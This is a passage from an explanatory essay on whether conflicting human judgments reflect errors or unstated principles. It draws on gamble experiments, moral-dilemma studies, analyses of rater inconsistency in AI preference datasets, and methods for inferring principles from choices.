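Suppose we tell the person who excuses the film download but condemns the AI company that both cases involve copying without paying. If they withdraw one of the verdicts, that verdict was probably an error. If they keep both and name a difference, such as profit, a hidden principle is more likely. If they keep both without naming a difference, we learn little, because they could be tired, stubborn or following a principle they can't state.

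This test assumes that people judge better once they see how their answers fit together. Much of the evidence comes from choices between gambles. The odds and prizes are fixed, so participants have little room to assume unstated facts, and decision theorists have formal rules, called axioms, that determine when two choices conflict.

### Savage changes his mind

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented two choices to Leonard Savage, a statistician who was building a theory of rational choice on such axioms. The table shows the choices as Savage later did, as a lottery with 100 tickets and prizes in dollars.

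| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| First choice, riskier | nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Second choice, safer | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Second choice, riskier | nothing | $2.5 million | nothing |

Savage took the safer gamble in the first choice and the riskier one in the second, as many people do. But within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble we take. According to the independence axiom, what two gambles share shouldn't affect the choice between them. Tickets 1 to 11 offer the same prizes in both choices, so we should take the safer gamble both times or the riskier one both times. When Savage saw this, he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

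Someone else could keep both choices and point to a difference between them. In the first, the riskier gamble could lose us a fortune that is otherwise certain, while in the second we will probably win nothing whichever gamble we take. The ticket table makes this difference harder to notice because it draws attention to what the gambles share. Savage still felt drawn to his original answer.

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people similar choices, with no real money at stake. About six in ten broke Savage's axiom, as he first had. These people then read an argument for following the axiom, and the rest read an argument for breaking it. When everyone chose again, most people in both groups kept their original choices.

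Twenty-nine people are too few to establish much, but a later replication used 147 participants and real payments. It is one of two recent replications that *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites. Of the 60 people who broke the axiom at first, 32 followed it after reading an argument for it. Of the 87 who followed it at first, 33 broke it after reading an argument against it. The share who broke the axiom therefore stayed at about 41%, although only 28 people broke it both times.

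Some participants had initially broken the axiom the other way, by taking the risk in the first choice and playing safe in the second. There is no well-known argument for that pattern, and most of these participants gave it up. By the end, 50 people were making Allais's pair of choices and only 11 the reverse. This is what we would expect if people keep only the inconsistencies they can defend. However, participants never read a defence of the reverse pattern, and might have kept it if they had.

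### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any conflict. Their 110 participants, mostly students, saw six axioms. For each one, they decided whether to have it determine their choices between gambles or to make those choices themselves. They made the same decision about the opposite of each axiom, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C instead of A". On average, about 85% accepted each axiom and 11% accepted each opposite.

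The participants then made 33 choices between gambles that earlier studies had found likely to produce violations of the axioms. Accepting an axiom evidently didn't help people follow it. Those who had accepted an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't accepted it, and the difference wasn't significant.

Finally, participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, and could change the choices, the rule, both or neither. Across 468 conflicts with the axioms, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped it in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards.

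The 37% are harder to interpret. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that people got tired. In a version where participants had to pay $1 to reject a rule, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. But some participants may have accepted a rule in general and made an exception to it. They weren't asked on the revision screen to name a difference between the cases, so we can't tell who was tired and who had a principled reason for the exception.

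The opposite rules help us estimate how many people revise merely because a rule is on the screen. The table shows how often participants changed their choices to fit each rule.

| Rule | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Changed choices to fit its opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction consistency | 78% of 63 conflicts | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 66% of 41 | 0% of 22 |
| Making the same choice when asked again | 79% of 52 | 43% of 7 |
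| Taking a gamble that is at least as likely to beat any given amount | 29% of 194 | 44% of 16 |
| Independence | 34% of 96 | 24% of 29 |
| Independence, in a larger online study | 31% of 471 | 31% of 216 |

For a sixth rule, closely related to independence, the figures were 55% and 25%, but from only 22 and eight conflicts.

People clearly favoured contraction consistency and transitivity over their opposites. Sen's polite guest and Maurice break these two conditions for good reasons, but concerns about manners and cowardice don't arise in an anonymous choice between gambles. In the online study of independence, people were as willing to change their choices to follow a nonsensical rule as to follow the axiom, so their revisions are poor evidence that they thought they had made a mistake.

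### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree less when we compare results for the same axiom. Slovic and Tversky tested only independence, while the 47% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's study combines six axioms. For independence alone, Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants changed their choices in 34% of conflicts, dropped the axiom in 16% and left 47% unresolved.

The studies also differed in what they showed people. Slovic and Tversky gave an argument to everyone, including people who had followed the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had accepted a rule and then broken it, and gave nobody a reason for breaking it. This design can reveal people who return to an axiom, but not people who would abandon it after hearing a good objection. In the 147-person replication, more than half of those who had broken the axiom switched to following it, but overall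 compliance didn't rise because about as many people switched the other way.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data and found that people revised significantly more for the axiom than for its opposite with only two axioms, contraction consistency and transitivity. They then tested contraction consistency on 451 new participants online. Those who had accepted and broken the axiom corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect is real, but much smaller than in the laboratory, where the equivalent figures were about 71% and 17%. About half of the new participants also accepted the opposite rule, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully.

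Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when someone points them out. If so, keeping both judgments reflects confusion at least as often as principle. They also say that people may simply reject independence, and revision rates can't separate these explanations. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence anyway, since only seven conflicts involved the opposite of making the same choice twice.

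Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design so that participants could see a reason to break an axiom. One of their choices was between these two gambles:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of paying €30, but Gamble 1 has a 62% chance of paying at least €9 and Gamble 2 has only a 58% chance. Gamble 1 is therefore the better choice under the axiom. But if the last column comes up, anyone who took Gamble 1 gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. Someone who wants to avoid that regret might prefer Gamble 2. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of people chose it.

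Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules and let participants review all the relevant choices, whether or not they conflicted. They called a violation a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up wanting the axiom, and intentional if the person kept breaking the axiom and ended up not wanting it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional.

The researchers deliberately chose gambles in which regret might matter, so this isn't a general rate. Even with these gambles, intentional violations of the axiom in the example above didn't significantly outnumber mistakes. The researchers also counted violations as intentional when people declined an axiom because they didn't understand it. Together, the experiments suggest that the share of conflicts people treat as errors depends heavily on whether they can see a reason for the difference between their judgments,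 so we can't use a figure from gambles to estimate how many conflicting moral judgments are mistakes.

### When the principle gives way

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants gave up their choices more readily than their rules, but a moral principle can be easier to change. In a 2015 study by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel, people who strongly agreed that we should do whatever saves the most lives considered a single dilemma in which almost everyone refuses to do so. Afterwards, they agreed less with the principle, and the change was still there several hours later.

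The difference may come from how confident people are in their judgments. Few of us have firm feelings about a 20% chance of €30, so we revise those judgments to fit a sensible rule, but many of us are surer that a particular killing is wrong than we are of any general theory. Under reflective equilibrium, too, we should revise the commitment we hold less firmly.

Someone who rates the principle lower after seeing the counterexample may have abandoned it, or may still accept it with an exception for killing an innocent person. To find out which, we could then ask them to rewrite the principle and judge new cases. A learner that recorded only the drop in agreement might lower its estimate of how much they care about saving lives, when they had instead added a second value.

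### Revising to please the experimenter

People may withdraw a judgment because they think the experimenter wants them to, as many students in Royzman's study gave up their reasons under pressure in an interview. This may also have happened in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 36% of conflicts and dropped the axiom in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices in 27% and dropped the axiom in 30%. People who changed their choices responded faster than people who dropped the axiom (28 seconds against 41). The faster group may have preferred the axiom more strongly, as Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest, but some may just have been deferring to it.

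The opposite rules are a good control, because a participant who wants to please should follow those too. Herweg and colleagues object that absurd rules make the real axioms look better by comparison. Researchers could avoid this by showing the two kinds of rules to different people. They could also invite participants to reconsider pairs of judgments that don't conflict. If people revise these as often as conflicting pairs, the invitation is causing the revisions.

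For moral judgments, we could give one group an argument for treating the film and the AI training alike and another group an argument for treating them differently. A person with a firm principle should keep both verdicts whichever argument they get. If people mostly agree with the argument they were given, we have learned more about how persuasive the arguments are than about what those people value.

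### Naming a difference afterwards

People who keep both judgments can also invent a difference on the spot. The film and the AI training differ in so many ways that almost anyone could find one. As a baseline, we could tell other people that someone judged two cases differently, then show them two cases that differ only in something trivial, such as the colour of the company's logo. If they readily come up with a moral reason for the difference in judgment, naming a difference is weak evidence of a principle.

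It would be better to check the stated difference against judgments the person made before we pointed out the conflict. Suppose someone judges 20 cases of copying. We show them two that seem to conflict, and they say that profit explains the difference. We then check whether profit also predicts their other 18 verdicts. If profit were irrelevant and had a 50% chance of matching each verdict, it would match 14 or more of them only about 1.5% of the time. As with contrast cases, profit must vary separately from power and scale.

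If we asked for the 18 verdicts after the person had named profit, they might adjust their answers to match. A close fit would then show that they can follow the principle, but not that they were already following it.

### Which case came first

People who sincerely revise their views can still reach different conclusions depending on the order in which they consider the cases. In a 2012 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, philosophers were more likely to accept the doctrine of double effect after judging the cases in one order than in the other. They seem to have adjusted the principle to fit verdicts that the order had already influenced.

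In a follow-up study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers were as susceptible as other academics, including those philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion before the study.

The order of arguments and choices may matter too. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had a different group rate the arguments for and against the independence axiom before choosing. These people tended to rate the argument for breaking the axiom higher, but then mostly followed the axiom in their choices.

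Telling people to think harder is therefore not enough. Researchers can measure the effect of order by randomly assigning it, for instance by asking half the participants about the film first and half about the AI company first. This shows how much order matters on average, but not which individuals it affected. To identify them, we could bring the same people back after a few weeks and reverse the order. Since answers to difficult moral questions can change between sessions anyway, a comparison group should see the cases in the same order both times.

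## How much of the inconsistency in AI training data is error?

Raters who produce training data usually judge each answer once, and nobody shows them which of their judgments conflict, so we have to work out from the ratings alone how much of the inconsistency is error. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this with two existing datasets and concluded that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. They found some clear instability, but their headline figures also include many judgments that could be reasonable, so the data don't support any single percentage.

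### Similar prompts

In the first dataset, PRISM, people talked to AI models and rated the answers on a 100-point scale. In the second, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. The researchers looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair of ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

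A program chose the similar prompts by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring how closely the lists matched. This works well for finding texts on the same topic, but it can miss the detail that matters to a judgment. For example, a question about copying a film to watch and one about copying a film to sell could easily count as similar. Someone who judged them differently because they object to profiting from copies would then look inconsistent.

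In PRISM, the bigger problem is that the answers often differed. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In most of the rest, people gave different ratings to different answers, as raters are supposed to do. Some of those answers may have been nearly the same, but we can't assume all of them were.

The measured rate of inconsistency also depends on the cut-off. Fifteen points is about one standard deviation of the shifts in a person's ratings, so ordinary variation will often exceed it. In a wider pool of similar prompts, 54% of PRISM pairs and 37% of PluriHarms pairs differed by 15 points or more. Raising the cut-off to two of each rater's own standard deviations reduced these figures to 21% and 15%.

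The PluriHarms figure also includes differences that the researchers expected. All 673 comparisons came from just seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. For example, they expected people to object more to a question about which personal details a school records than to one about how it records grades. The paper's appendix treats a rater as consistent if they rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, but the 35.7% figure includes the same ratings as inconsistent. (The main text defines consistency differently, but only the appendix's definition fits the totals.) These expected differences account for about 106 of the 240 inconsistent comparisons, and without them the rate is about 20%.

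### When are two prompts equivalent?

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the two prompts equivalent.

| Subject of both prompts | How the prompts differ | Average harm ratings | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | One asks about senior executives, the other about the chief executive | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
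| Finding weaknesses in an app | One adds "without exploiting them", the other asks for detailed steps | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | One mentions ignoring alarms, the other suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

One person rated the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. The researchers treat such gaps as constructed preferences, which could be right. But careless raters should err in both directions and roughly cancel each other out, whereas people rated the first prompt about 15 points more harmful on average. This suggests that many of them were reacting to the same thing.

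They may have been reacting to apparent intent. The first prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly, which sounds like sabotage, while the second asks how to maximise power output, which sounds more like a question from a reckless engineer. Someone who judges a request partly by what the asker seems to want would be following a principle. We could test this by keeping the technical terms the same and changing only the stated purpose.

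The researchers accept elsewhere that intent matters. They expected people to find a question about self-injury less harmful if the asker said they wanted to avoid the risks. But 11% of raters rated that version over 15 points more harmful, which the researchers interpret as a sign of non-attitudes. These raters may instead have worried that someone who asks about avoiding the risks is in danger.

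A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree and that independent checks would help. Until someone does those checks, we can't tell how many of these gaps are rater errors and how many are distinctions the researcher overlooked.

### Different ratings for identical content

Exact repeats largely avoid this problem. The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave conflicting ratings to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The table shows how the researchers classified the 44 cases.

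| Type of content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual questions | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Moral or political questions | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

A measurement artifact is a rating that suggests the person misunderstood the task or wasn't paying attention. For example, one person gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that only repeated the user's message. The one genuine preference came from someone who gave 63 and 85 to an answer agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person. The researchers thought this person had real but unsettled views.

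The researchers relied heavily on their own judgment to assign these labels, calling a case a non-attitude mainly when they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about the exchange. Since they considered the type of content when choosing a label, the neat pattern in the table is partly a result of their method. They also matched the prompt, the answer and the model, but not the earlier conversation. Someone who gives "You're welcome!" 100 points after good advice may give it only 50 after bad advice.

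Only four of the 44 cases concern moral or political questions. Most of the non-attitudes are about greetings, and a person who has no real opinion of "Hi there!" may still have firm opinions about AI companies. The 44 cases show that identical content can get very different ratings, but the researchers looked only at repeats with conflicting ratings, so we don't know how often this happens.

### What the filter removes

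The best-known result in the paper is that dropping the least consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers didn't identify these raters by repeating questions or even by comparing similar ones. They used language models to sort the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme:

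inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The researchers take this as a sign of weak or absent preferences, but a person who makes distinctions within a theme can also get a high ratio. Suppose two people each rate five privacy prompts, and each person's ratings of random prompts have a variance of 1,000.

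| What the rater objects to | Three prompts about public figures | Two prompts about private individuals | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every privacy prompt | 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Only those about private individuals | 10, 10, 10 | 90, 90 | 1,536 | 1.5 |

The filter would be more likely to remove the second rater than the first, even if the second gave the same ratings every time. It doesn't distinguish people who answer at random from people whose principles don't match the themes, and it removes both.

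This could also explain why the less consistent raters were more lenient. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency tends to make ratings more permissive. In the example, the second rater is more lenient (an average of 42, compared with the first rater's 90) because they make exceptions. If many raters are like this, filtering makes the data stricter without making it more accurate.

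The flipped verdicts come from simulated panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the more consistent half disagreed with panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn from the less consistent half disagreed on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 is only about 11% of them, and the headline figure seems to add the two counts. Small panels can also change their verdict by chance. To measure the filter's effect, we would need to compare it with dropping half the raters at random.

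Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also recommend a much better test, repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, preferably in a later session. This would measure instability directly, although a person with a stable bias would still pass. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### How often people reverse a moral choice

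The repeated kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected provide better evidence about instability. Across their two studies, people departed from their usual choice on controversial pairs about 10 to 18% of the time, and individuals differed widely. Boerstler and colleagues also cite a 2023 study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20% of participants changed their verdict.

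Individual participants were much more consistent than we might expect from how divided they were as a group. In one pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time overall, but each person gave their own more common answer 86% of the time on average. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 20 planned showings of the pair would do so only about 59% of the time. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly settled views, although the pooled answers alone could look like guessing.

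If we asked this question once, we would still get a person's less usual answer about one time in seven. We can't treat that as an error rate, because someone torn between two values may have a good reason for either answer, and someone with a firm prejudice might give the same answer every time.

Later interviews suggest that many people do feel torn. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Flanigan and Si (2026), describes a 2025 study by Keswani and colleagues in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should get a kidney. One participant said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision" about choosing between 10 more years for a patient with a dependent and 20 more for a patient without one.

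When Flanigan and Si coded the transcripts, 18 of the 20 people showed some sign of indecision, and eight showed it in at least two of their three choices. The signs included phrases such as "probably" and "I guess", which people also use when they are fairly sure, so the count of 18 may be too high.

### Principles about the whole rule

Flanigan and Si also show that a person can look inconsistent because their principle is about the rule for deciding all cases rather than about individual cases. In their model, people have priorities for this rule, such as proportionality, the view that each group should get a certain share of the benefits.

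Suppose someone thinks that 60% of kidneys should go to younger patients, who have more years to gain, and 40% to older patients. They judge a rule by how far it departs from these shares:

score = −(younger share − 0.6)² − (older share − 0.4)²

Two kidneys are available, and a younger and an older patient are waiting for each. We ask someone which patient should get the first kidney.

| Who gets the second kidney | Score if the first goes to the younger patient | Score if the first goes to the older patient | Better choice |
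|---|---|---|---|
| Younger patient | −0.32 | −0.02 | Older, by 0.30 |
| Older patient | −0.02 | −0.72 | Younger, by 0.70 |

The right answer depends on the second kidney, which our question didn't mention. The person could deal with this by keeping count, choosing the younger patient in six of ten such questions and the older patient in four. Their answers would match their usual choice only 60% of the time, even though they had followed their principle perfectly. Ten coin tosses would match their more common side about as often.

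Alternatively, they could average over both possibilities for the second kidney. The younger patient then comes out ahead by 0.20, so they would choose the younger patient every time and look perfectly consistent.

A standard learner makes the same mistake whether the person looks consistent or seems to be guessing. It gives younger patients a higher score than older ones, so a machine that always picks the patient with the higher score will give every kidney to a younger patient. With two kidneys, giving both to younger patients scores −0.32, while giving one to each age group scores −0.02.

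If the person wants equal shares, their answers may not reveal this. Each patient is then the better choice by 0.5 in one row of the table and the worse choice by 0.5 in the other, so the two rows cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of comparisons between single decisions can reveal a priority whose effects cancel like this. The priority doesn't affect which option the person favours. At most it makes their other priorities seem weaker, which the learner can't distinguish from slightly noisier answers.

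This can make a minor concern look like the only one. In an example based on theirs, someone puts 90% of the weight on sharing two kidneys equally between two patients and 10% on favouring the one who is their relative. The person's answers reveal only the preference for the relative, so the learner gives both kidneys to the relative. This rule scores 0.10, compared with 0.95 for the best rule and 0 for the worst.

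The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every possible outcome of the other cases. Someone who believes that hospitals already favour younger patients might consistently choose older ones, creating a pattern in their answers. But the learner would probably mistake this pattern for a preference for older patients. It would be better to specify the outcomes of other cases in the question, for example by asking who should get this kidney if the last one went to a younger patient.

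Other principles work the same way, such as helping whoever is worst off overall, or treating patients alike if they differ only in race. So does the view that downloading a film is fine as long as few people do it. Some of the reversals in the kidney experiments could have a similar cause, because participants judged 60 pairs in each session and may have tried to balance their choices. We could test this by checking whether people were more likely to switch to an older patient after choosing several younger ones.

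### Letting people say they can't decide

People can also look inconsistent because they aren't allowed to decline to choose. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone forced to choose between options they can't compare will appear irrational to a learning system. The person may pick at random and make the opposite choice the next time. They might be quite sure that neither option is better, but they have no way to report that.

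Flanigan and Si distinguish two kinds of indecision by adding up the reasons for each option separately. In this example, the person's priorities favour patient A by the same small amount in both rows.

| State | Support for patient A | Support for patient B | Total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Indifference | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two options' scores, so it treats an agonising choice and a trivial one alike if that difference is the same. In Flanigan and Si's model, a person is indifferent when the two scores' total is below a certain threshold, and in conflict when the total is above it but the difference is small relative to the total.

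One study used simulated people to test what happens when someone who is undecided has to answer anyway. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and others chose the patient most like themselves. The system learning from their answers got the weights of their priorities wrong by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. This made little difference to most decisions. The average loss was 0.5 to 2.6% of what was at stake, but in the worst cases it reached 17 to 39%.

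Allowing people to report indecision made learning much faster in most of the simulations. With moderately high thresholds for making a decision, the error in the learned weights fell to 0.014 after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2. The error was 0.16 when people always chose, even though the learner had a correct model of how they did so. It was largest, at 0.34, when the learner discarded the questions that people couldn't decide. An undecided answer is useful because it is evidence that the two sides are nearly balanced or that neither matters much.

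Having people specify which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference, so a single "can't decide" button might be enough. But Flanigan and Si point out that real people might press it to save effort. Their learner also chose the questions predicted to be most informative. Keswani and colleagues warn that how well this approach works depends on the learner's assumptions about people's preferences and how much their answers vary, so the gains could be smaller in practice.

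The simulations also left out priorities such as proportionality. Someone who wants equal shares might press "can't decide" when they mean that it depends on who gets the other kidney. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and using the descriptions to interpret their choices.

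## How can a learning system find an unstated principle, and what should it do if it cannot tell?

Asking people to describe their priorities, as Flanigan and Si suggest, works only for priorities they have noticed. To find a hidden principle, a learning system can look for it in the person's judgments or interview the person until they notice it. Either approach can produce a principle that fits the judgments but that the person doesn't hold, so the system has to test what it finds and decide how to act when the tests are inconclusive.

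### Using a flexible model to find what a simple one lacks

A simple model of people's judgments gets some of them wrong because it lacks a distinction, and others because the judgments are noisy. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, separate these errors in four steps:

1. Fit a simple model, with parts that we can interpret, to a large set of judgments.
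2. Fit a flexible model, such as a neural network, to the same judgments.
3. Find the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what these cases have in common, add it to the simple model, and repeat until the simple model predicts about as well as the flexible one.

The "regret" refers to avoidable errors. If the flexible model can predict a judgment, the judgment probably follows some pattern, and a good simple model should be able to predict it too.

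It might seem easier to look for the cases where the simple model disagrees most with the people. But the gap between the model and the data includes noise:

average squared gap = average squared true error + variance of the noise

Suppose the simple model's true error has an average square of 0.01 and the noise in the raw answers has a variance of 0.04. The average squared gap between the model and the answers is then 0.05, and 80% of it is noise. If the flexible model's errors have an average square of 0.0025 and are unrelated to the simple model's errors, the average squared gap between the two models is 0.0125, and 80% of that is the simple model's true error. This works only with enough data for the flexible model to be more accurate than the raw answers. In small samples, the neural network that Agrawal and colleagues used predicted worse than their simple models.

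They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it couldn't save everyone. They used about 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their simple model gave each type of character a value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty from a side if saving it meant swerving, and another if the people on that side were crossing illegally.

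The largest gap between this model and the data was probably noise. In one dilemma, 99% of 649 people chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, but in 44 similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26% chose to kill the humans. The neural network predicted 17% for the first dilemma.

Comparing the two models was more useful. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a human who was crossing illegally, and could swerve into an animal that was crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, the neural network predicted 27%, and the real figure was 30%. The simple model overestimated this share because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. People seemed to follow a further principle, that humans come before animals regardless of who is crossing legally. The researchers added this principle and a similar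 one about age to the simple model, along with four other contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas.

After four rounds of such additions, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the neural network's. Even a table of the most common answer to every dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time, since people disagree. The researchers then tested three of the patterns they had found in preregistered experiments with new participants:

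- People were 11 to 28 percentage points less likely to save a criminal than another human when the alternative was a dog.
- People were more forgiving of children who crossed illegally on their own than of children who did so with an adult. Three of the four predicted differences were significant.
- When there was no crossing signal, people treated men and large people almost as if they were crossing illegally, but gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt. All four predicted differences were significant.

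The pattern about children seems like a principle many people would accept, because children may not know they are breaking a rule. The researchers suggest that the last pattern comes from motivated reasoning, in which people decide whom they want to save and then interpret the ambiguous signal to fit. Many people would probably disown that pattern if they saw it written down. The method found both patterns in the same way, so it can identify a distinction that affects judgments but can't show whether people endorse it.

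In the original method, a researcher has to look at the cases and think of the missing distinction. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) use a language model for this step. They use Centaur, a large model of human behaviour, to find the gaps in a simple model, and the language model to propose revisions. In a task where people chose between options with several features, the revised models predicted people's choices about as well as the randomness in those choices allowed.

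Finding gaps this way usually takes far more judgments than one person can provide. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes an application to a board game that used 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players. We can pool judgments from many people, but a distinction that improves predictions for the group may not matter to a particular person in it.

### Writing the principles down

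Language models can suggest principles from much less data. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) start with people's choices between pairs of AI answers and look for a short list of principles that would reproduce those choices. This reverses the Constitutional AI method, which uses written principles to produce judgments.

A language model first reads people's individual choices and proposes principles that could explain them, such as preferring the more polite answer. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the comparisons, and the program keeps those that match people's choices most often. Testing each principle on other comparisons is essential because a language model can invent a reason for almost any single choice.

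Findeis and colleagues checked the method on choices they had created from known rules. In one set of 30 comparisons, the rules were to prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The recovered principles were often very close to the real ones. The researchers also reversed the choices in a set of human ratings, so that the language model's own preferences would usually give the wrong answer. With principles recovered from 65 of these comparisons, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices in new comparisons, against 27% for a language model without the principles.

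By default, the method discards any principle that applies to less than 10% of the comparisons, since these may not generalise. But a hidden principle can be just as narrow. For example, Sen's polite guest cares about leaving the last apple, though this rarely affects what he takes. With a lower threshold, the method could keep his principle, but it would also keep more principles that fit the judgments by luck.

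A list of principles also leaves open what to do when they conflict. Suppose we find that someone objects to profiting from copies but thinks poor students should have access to films. We still don't know how they would judge a poor student who sells copies to other poor students. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by applying the same lists in different ways. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

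Majority voting matched 69.5% of the choices used to select the principles but only 60.7% of new ones, losing nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The language model did better on new choices, at 64.5%, but it could fill gaps in the list with its own preferences, so we can't credit the principles with all of its accuracy. In more than a quarter of the comparisons where two language models both applied a given principle, they differed on which answer it favoured. A single model gave inconsistent answers about 20% of the time.

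Clifford and colleagues improved the principles by discarding weak candidates early and having a language model rewrite others after seeing where they succeeded and failed. We did something similar with boxing, when an unexpected judgment led us to replace a broad harm principle with a narrower one. With the improved principles, majority voting matched 64.6% of new choices, close to the language model's 65.5%. Even the improved lists miss about a third of the choices. Some of those misses will come from noise, and others may reflect distinctions that nobody has written down.

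In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the differences between the two answers in each pair rather than with people's choices. Their program finds about 32 recurring differences in a dataset, such as whether an answer uses emojis or refuses a request, and a language model describes each one in words. They then check which differences predict what people choose. Across seven datasets, predictions based on these differences achieved about two thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing, and the reward model is much harder to interpret.

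Their method can also show which preferences a dataset cannot reveal. If the answers in each pair never differ in how secular they are, no number of ratings will show whether people care about that. Our original pair of copying cases has a similar gap, because profit, power and scale change together. A developer can find such gaps and add the missing contrast cases before paying for ratings.

In one dataset, people had also explained their choices. According to a language model, 60% of these explanations matched at least one difference the program had identified in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen differences absent from the pair. So the program often finds reasons that people give. For the other 40%, people may have misreported their reasons, or the program may have missed them.

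### Asking people what they attend to

A system can ask people directly for their reasons. Peng, Sun and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, propose asking people which features of an option they like as well as which option they prefer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, go further and interview people about what they pay attention to when they choose, using a method called moral graph elicitation. They take this approach because people tend to reply with slogans when asked for their values.

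They count something as a value only if the person cares about it for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend will check that it is open and may look for a place quiet enough to talk. Only the quiet could be a value in their sense. This is close to our earlier distinction between values and proxies. An interviewer who hears that a company's profits matter could ask what is bad about them, and might find that the person is really concerned with whether illustrators can still earn a living.

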